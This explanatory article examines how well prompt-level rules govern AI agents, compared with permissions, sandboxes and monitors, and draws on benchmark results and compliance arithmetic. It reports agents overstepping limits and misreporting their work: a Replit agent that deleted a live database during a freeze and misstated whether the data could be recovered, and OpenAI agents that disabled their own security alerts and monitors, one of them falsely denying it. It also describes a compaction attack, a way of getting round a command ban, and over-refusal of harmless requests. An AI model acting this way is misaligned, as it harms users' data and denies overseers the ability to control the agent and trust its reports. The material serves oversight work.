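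In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) also found no clear effect of rule files on success with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, but the experiment had only 17 tasks and could have missed even a large effect. In the failures Khatri examined, the agents had made design or programming mistakes that no fact in the rule file would have prevented.

One line in a rule file did seem useful. It warned that a project's full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude ran the full set 2.4 times per session instead of 3.7, and finished sooner. The sample was tiny, but the effect is plausible because Claude could not have known how long the tests take before running them.

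### What better wording can buy

Rewording a rule takes little effort, and Sonnet 5 kept the rule in 17 or 72 percent of sessions depending on the wording. A programmer whose agent keeps breaking a rule should therefore try stating it directly, in the file that the agent loads automatically, and then count the violations again. The test should use the same agent that will do the work, because the best wording for gpt-oss-120b was a poor one for Sonnet 5. None of these experiments compared a rule in capitals or tags with the same rule in plain type, so they give no reason to expect capitals or tags to work better than a clear sentence.

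No wording made any agent dependable. With its best wording, Opus 5 still left out at least one comment in 22 percent of sessions, and no text made the agents respect a ban consistently. McMillan recommends adding automatic checks on the finished code and hooks, which are small programs that the harness runs at set points in a session. A hook can check for the comment after every edit and report to the agent which function lacks it. Such feedback often works. When Ding and colleagues told four models which checks they had failed, the share of tasks without any violation rose by 7 to 17 percentage points. If the project's software also rejects code without the comment, all the code it accepts will contain the comment, however the rule is worded.

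A program can enforce a ban on AI contributions in a similar way by closing every contribution from a known AI account. Rules such as "choose the simplest solution" or "ask before doing anything risky" are much harder to check with a program. Programmers depend most on wording for rules like these, and a test with a fixed comment reveals little about how well that wording works.

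## Safety rules written in prompts as a means of oversight

A coding agent that leaves out a comment does no harm, but developers also write rules that are meant to prevent harm. A company with a customer service agent might put these lines in its system prompt:

```
Never delete a customer record.
Ask a manager before refunding more than 100 euros.
Do not give medical advice.
```

The records rule limits what the agent may do, the refund rule requires a person's approval, and the medical advice rule is a content policy. If nothing outside the model enforces these rules, they form a prompt-level safety specification.

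*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) examined 14 policy layers in deployed products and found that five depend on the model obeying its prompt. None of the 13 academic proposals it examined does, and seven of them use a separate program that applies the policy without using a model.

### Informing, complying and knowing

The company's refund rule has to convey to the model what the company wants, the model has to comply, and the manager has to be able to check whether it did.

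A prompt informs the model of a rule if the rule is clear, but the model follows it only some of the time, as the experiments with rule files showed. The manager can't learn from the prompt what the agent did, because the company writes the prompt before the agent acts. The company could add "Report every refund above 100 euros", but the same model would write the report, and the report could be wrong. The payment system's records are a much better source.

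Experiments often measure the effect of informing a model of a rule together with the model's compliance. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 received requests that tempted it to break a policy. Adding the policy to its prompt reduced forbidden tool calls from more than 98 percent of cases to between 13 and 15 percent, depending on the set of tests. Most of that improvement probably comes from informing the model, since an agent can hardly follow a rule it has never seen. The remaining 13 to 15 percent better measures how often the agent fails to comply. The policy also made the agent refuse about 9 percent of harmless requests.

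A model may also have the rule in its prompt but lack a fact needed to apply it. Suppose the prompt forbids sending price lists to competitors, and a user asks the agent to send one to Maria. If nothing in the conversation shows that Maria works for a competitor, the agent can't tell that the rule applies. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested such cases by adding an organisation's general rules to the system prompt while withholding the facts about particular people and files. Adding the rules reduced violations in risky cases from 95.3 to 40.7 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 still broke the policy in 25 percent of cases and the much smaller GPT-5.4 nano in 85 percent. A program that looks up Maria's employer before the email goes out would supply the missing fact, which more forceful wording can't do.

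The same policy can have opposite effects on two models. *SOCpilot* (2026) tested models that help security teams respond to attacks, running each model 200 times with the policy in the prompt and 200 times without it. The policy slightly lowered the share of runs with a violation for GPT-5.2 and greatly raised it for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On the paper's scale, the increase was as large as a rise from 5 to 50 percent would be. All the violations concerned actions that needed approval, and perhaps naming those actions made Claude propose them more often. A company that tested the policy only on GPT-5.2 would have missed the increase in Claude's violations.

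### Safety instructions or checks on each action

A company can also check each action just before the agent carries it out. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, July 2026) compares this with safety instructions in the system prompt. The benchmark has 580 scenarios in areas such as email, calendars and customer service. In 182 of them, something goes wrong, such as a tool returning an error, incomplete data or output that contains planted instructions.

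The checks intercept every tool call that the agent proposes. They look for wrong or missing arguments, for necessary calls that the agent has skipped, and for calls that serve no purpose. If a check finds a problem, it sends the agent an explanation and lets it try again up to twice. After that, the software blocks the call and alerts a person. These are the changes in score, in percentage points, for four of the six models:

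| Model | Safety instructions in the prompt | Checks on each tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | +0.3 | +2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.4 | +5.7 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | −0.3 | +2.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +5.5 | +7.7 |

For the three stronger models, the instructions changed the outcome of about two scenarios in 580, too few to distinguish from chance. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained much more. Naik and colleagues point out that it often chose the wrong tool, which instructions about using tools can correct. The checks helped every model. With Claude Opus 4.5, they turned 30 of 151 failures into successes and two of 429 successes into failures. The net gain was 28 scenarios, or 4.8 percentage points, somewhat less than the 5.7 in the comparison.

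The experiment is weaker evidence about safety than it looks, because an agent passes a scenario only if it makes the expected tool calls and gives a correct answer. An agent that forgets to check for a calendar conflict therefore fails just as one that obeys a planted instruction does. The strongest models failed mostly by leaving out necessary calls, and one of the three checks tests for missing calls. A fairer comparison would have put the content of the checks into the prompt. As it is, the checks may have done better because of what they test for, when they act, or both.

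Claude Sonnet 4.5 runs all three checks, so they are also not simple programs, although the paper calls them "rule-based". The same model helped write the scenarios and judged the results, so part of the gain may come from the checks steering agents towards answers that this model considers correct. Seven of the eight researchers work at Vectara, which sells one of the agent platforms in the test. The results still suggest that a general reminder to be safe makes little difference to a strong model, which is consistent with the small effects of other general phrases.

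### Can a model apply a policy it has just read?

Rules against deleting records are simple, but content policies can contain dozens of rules with exceptions. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether models can apply such policies. Each model read a policy and a finished conversation between a user and a chatbot, and had to list every rule the chatbot had broken. The benchmark has 1,000 conversations, each with three policies of increasing difficulty.

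In one conversation, a startup founder wants to store voice recordings from people's homes without asking for consent each time. The easiest policy forbids the chatbot to outline steps for automatically collecting sensitive voice data without asking users. The middle policy adds exceptions and conditions. For example, if the user mentions children and the chatbot acknowledges the risk, it may give the steps but must also explain how to verify the parents' consent.

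The hardest policy uses concepts that the researchers' models invented, so that the model under test can't rely on what it already knows. In this case, a conversation enters "Lapsed Standing" when the chatbot has given ready-to-use technical material and the user has revealed that the company lacks a required registration. Other rules then refer to this status. The table shows how often, in percent, three of the models listed exactly the right rules:

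| Policy | Average number of rules | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rules | 16 | 54.0 | 58.1 | 52.7 |
| With exceptions and conditions | 29 | 35.3 | 30.4 | 19.3 |
| With invented concepts | 33 | 12.9 | 13.7 | 3.5 |

An exact list is a strict requirement. If its mistakes are independent, GPT-5.5 needs an accuracy of about 96 percent per rule to get 54 percent of the 16-rule policies completely right:

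```
0.962^16 ≈ 0.54
0.962^29 ≈ 0.33
0.962^33 ≈ 0.28
```

At the same accuracy, GPT-5.5 would get 33 percent of the 29-rule policies right, close to the 35.3 percent it achieved. Their greater length may therefore explain most of its first drop. Length can't explain the fall to 12.9 percent, so the invented concepts must have lowered the score substantially. Grok 4.3's score fell well below what length alone would predict, so it had difficulty with the exceptions too.

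GPT-5.5 made some of its mistakes by reacting to words rather than meaning. It sometimes treated a forbidden claim as the chatbot's own when the chatbot had only quoted or denied it. A common mistake with exceptions was to apply one because a single phrase matched, overlooking other details that ruled it out.

Some of the answers treated as correct may be wrong, because other language models set them by majority vote. Experts agreed with more than 90 percent of the verdicts in a sample, but with 16 to 33 rules per policy, even a few wrong verdicts would lower the exact scores noticeably. Zhang and colleagues also didn't test people on the same task.

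The benchmark measures whether a model can recognise violations in someone else's conversation, not how often it would break the policy itself. The results are therefore more relevant to companies that use a second model to monitor the first. How the monitor is prompted can affect its accuracy. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, which OpenAI built to apply custom policies, found the exact set of broken rules in 2.0 percent of the conversations with exceptions when it read the whole policy, and in 42.3 percent when it judged one rule at a time with only the relevant context. Judging rules separately takes many more calls to the model, and it did not help GPT-5.5 with the easiest or the hardest policies.

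### A small risk repeated many times

Agents can take hundreds of steps in a session, and each one may be a new opportunity to break a rule. If the steps are independent, the formula for a program run without mistakes, which multiplies the chances for each step, also gives the chance of a session without a violation:

```
P(no violation in 50 steps) = 0.98^50 ≈ 0.36
```

A rule that the agent keeps 98 percent of the time therefore survives 50 steps only about 36 percent of the time. The table shows how quickly the chance falls at other rates:

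| Rule kept at each step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | almost 0% |
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 2% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

The only steps that count are those where the agent could break the rule. A customer service agent that answers 200 questions and handles two large refunds has two chances to skip the manager's approval.

Real steps are seldom independent, so the share of sessions without a violation can be much higher or lower than independence would give. Suppose the agent keeps the rule 98 percent of the time at each of the 50 steps. If all the violations fall in the same 2 percent of sessions, the other 98 percent have none. But if every session contains exactly one violation, equally likely to come at any step, the rate per step is still 98 percent and no session is free of violations.

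Violations cluster when they have a common cause, such as an ambiguous request that leads the agent to misread the rule from the start. Success at whole tasks shows a similar pattern. In the benchmark by Naik and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.3 percent on scenarios with one round of tool calls and 51.2 percent on those with seven. If each round had an independent 82.3 percent chance of success, only 26 percent of the seven-round scenarios would succeed. The comparison is rough because the two groups contain different scenarios, but treating the rounds as independent would clearly have been too pessimistic.

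An estimate that assumes a constant rate of compliance would be too optimistic if the agent follows the rule less often as a session goes on, as Claude did with the comment in McMillan's experiment. An agent that follows a rule 98 percent of the time for 25 steps and 90 percent of the time for the next 25 has only a 4 percent chance of getting through all 50 without breaking it. A company that tested only short sessions would measure the 98 percent rate and miss the later decline.

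A rule can also disappear in the middle of a session. When a conversation grows too long for the model, the harness replaces it with a summary, which is called compaction. If the user wrote "don't email anyone until I've checked the list" at the beginning and the summary omits this, the agent no longer has the rule. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) warns that agents may then take actions that the user explicitly forbade. *Governance Decay* (2026) describes an attack in which an attacker steers the summary so that it drops a legitimate rule. Its remedy is to pin the rules so that they survive compaction. Much of this evidence comes from artificial set-ups, and *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found no earlier study that had tested the loss of rules with leading models on realistic long tasks.

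OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks had more opportunities to take unwanted actions because it kept going. Each time an agent looks for a way around an obstacle instead of giving up, it may have another chance to break a rule. OpenAI paused internal access to the model after seeing failures that its earlier tests had not caught.

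### Instructions that agents broke or misread

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did so during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any changes, and despite explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval.

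The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he did. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry in a collection of incidents, describes the loss as permanent, which Fortune's account contradicts. The agent also said that it had "panicked", but that statement is no better as evidence than its statement about the data.

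The freeze, whatever it consisted of, left the agent able to delete the database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that this "should never be possible". The company responded by separating development databases from live ones "to prevent this categorically", in words NDTV quoted. It also improved its system for restoring data and began work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. Masad did not list a more strongly worded instruction among the remedies he announced.

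An agent can also do damage by reading too much into an instruction. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two such cases from its internal coding work. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), someone told an agent not to send messages while it searched the company's chat system. The agent later took this as a reason to turn off automatic alerts to the security team. Another agent had to move a program to a new set-up and match an existing example. It removed the program's safety monitor in the process, then falsely told its user that it had not.

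Two OpenAI agents considered whether to keep their safeguards, and both treated routine instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI doesn't know whether the agents were overzealous or tend to evade monitoring. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the company had also seen several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

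A clearer instruction might have prevented the problem with the alerts. "Don't send messages" could have been "Don't post in the chat while you search it, but leave automatic alerts on". But few people would think of alerts when they ask for a search, and nobody can list every safeguard an instruction leaves in place.

In two of the three cases, the agent gave a false account of the situation, and someone found the truth by looking at the data or the code. These cases show why a company shouldn't rely on an agent to report on itself. They can't be used to estimate how often agents break rules, because no one reports the sessions in which an agent follows them.

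### What prompt rules are good for

Even so, a company has good reasons to write its rules in the prompt. If it discovers that the agent is recommending a faulty product, it can add a sentence and have the new rule in force within minutes. Retraining the model would take far longer, and most companies can't retrain the models they use.

A lawyer or a nurse can also check a written content policy and object to it without knowing how to program, which is hardly possible with a rule stored in a model's weights. Zhang and colleagues make a similar case for policies in prompts, which people can inspect and adapt to each application. A company can publish its rules too, so that customers and regulators can compare them with what the agent does. But the published text shows only what the company asked for, so a regulator would also need records of the agent's behaviour.

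Many rules also need judgment. No program can decide with certainty whether a sentence about headaches is medical advice, but a language model given the rule can usually make a sensible decision. Prompts are also the only tool many users have. As *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* observes, the strongest forms of enforcement require programming skills or administrator rights.

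Finally, rules in the prompt reduce the number of violations that other safeguards have to catch. An agent whose prompt states the refund limit will usually refer larger refunds to the manager without first being blocked. If the prompt stops 85 of 100 violations and a later check stops 90 percent of the rest, only one or two get through. This assumes that the check catches the remaining violations as reliably as it would the others, but the remaining ones may well be the hardest to catch, especially if the check is a similar model that reads the same text.

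### Permissions and checks outside the model

The company could back up its three rules like this:

| Rule | Check outside the model | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Never delete a customer record | Give the agent a database account without the right to delete | The agent overwrites a record with blanks |
| Ask before refunding more than 100 euros | The payment program rejects larger refunds unless a manager has approved them | The agent splits 150 euros into two refunds of 75 |
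| Do not give medical advice | A second model reads each reply, and staff read a sample | The second model misses some advice or blocks harmless replies |

*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls a policy that exists only in the prompt a "Pretty Please" request. It recommends that developers use a hard mechanism, such as a permission, wherever they can define the policy precisely enough. This recommendation covers the rules about records and refunds but not the one about medical advice.

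Claude Code's settings show how permissions differ from prompt text. A developer can allow a command, forbid it, or require approval before it runs. Anthropic states that Claude Code enforces these settings, while instructions in a prompt or rule file only "shape what Claude tries to do". The program also resolves conflicts between settings. It blocks any command that matches a prohibition, even if a more specific setting allows it, so the result doesn't depend on how the model ranks its instructions.

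In a setting such as `Bash(ls *)`, unlike in most prompts, a single space can have an exact meaning. This setting covers the command `ls` but not `lsof`, while `Bash(ls*)` covers both.

Because these rules are so exact, they can miss a forbidden command that is written differently. A developer can forbid commands that begin with `git push`, which publishes code, but `git -C . push` does the same thing and is not blocked. Anthropic warns that such a rule blocks the form that Claude usually writes but is not a "security boundary". It recommends a sandbox for firm limits, in which the operating system restricts the files and network connections that a command can reach, however the command is written. If a developer forbids a tool completely, Claude Code removes it from the model's input.

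Lecture slides from UT Austin reduce oversight to what an agent can access and when it must ask for approval. Asking too often risks what the slides call prompt fatigue. A manager who gets 80 approval requests a day may start to approve them without reading them. It is better to make most harmful actions impossible and require approval only for the few that need a person's decision.

Some rules depend on a series of actions. Suppose one agent reads a confidential file and writes a summary, and a second agent emails the summary to a customer. A check of the email alone would find nothing wrong. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents FORGE, a system that tracks where each piece of information came from, even across several agents, and can apply a rule to the whole series of actions. The same approach would catch the split refund, because a program could add up all the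 customer's refunds and find the 150 euros.

A check outside the model may be no better than a rule in the prompt. *AgentPolicyForge* tested three models without special training as outside guards, and they let through 10 to 17 percent of violations, about as many as got through when Claude Sonnet 5 policed itself with the policy in its prompt. A guard trained for the task let through about 8 percent and blocked fewer harmless requests.

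Ordinary programs can be more dependable within their limits, but studies disagree about how much they help agents complete tasks. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that fixed checks before an action can raise the share of tasks that agents complete, because the checks stop mistakes that would have made the task impossible to finish. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) found no statistically significant effect from similar checks. The benefit presumably depends on how often an agent makes the mistakes that the program can catch.

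Monitoring shows an overseer what happened, but often only afterwards. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, warns that its system can miss problems and tells developers to keep human approval for important actions. It adds that because the monitor runs alongside the agent, an action may be complete before the monitor flags it, and stopping the agent doesn't undo the action. A late flag is acceptable for a badly worded email draft, which someone can still correct, but not for a deleted database without a backup. The October cases also show that the monitor has to run where the agent can't switch it off.

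### Testing a rule in many wordings

For rules that no program can enforce, the company has to find out by testing how often the agent keeps them. If an agent makes no mistakes in *n* independent tests, the company can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05     so     p ≈ 3 / n
```

A hundred tests without a failure therefore support a compliance rate of at least 97 percent per step. At 97 percent, the formula for repeated risk gives a 22 percent chance that the model follows the rule at all 50 steps. To support a rate of 99.9 percent, the company needs about 3,000 tests without a failure.

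The company would learn little about other situations by running the same test 3,000 times. A customer might ask "Is it safe to take two of these?", "What would you do if you were me?" or "My doctor said it's fine, right?", and the agent may follow the rule about medical advice for one wording and break it for another. If the company ran 300 tests for each of ten such wordings, it would have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure from any given wording that fails 1 percent of the time. It should look at the worst result as well as the average, since it can't control which wording customers use.

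The company should also vary the rule's wording, because one wording can work far better than another with the same meaning, as happened with the comment rule in Claude Sonnet 5. Some tests should come late in long sessions and after a summary has replaced the start of the conversation. The company should score every test from records of what the agent did, not from the agent's own account. It also has to repeat the tests when it changes models, since the policy that slightly helped GPT-5.2 made Claude Sonnet 4.6 much worse.
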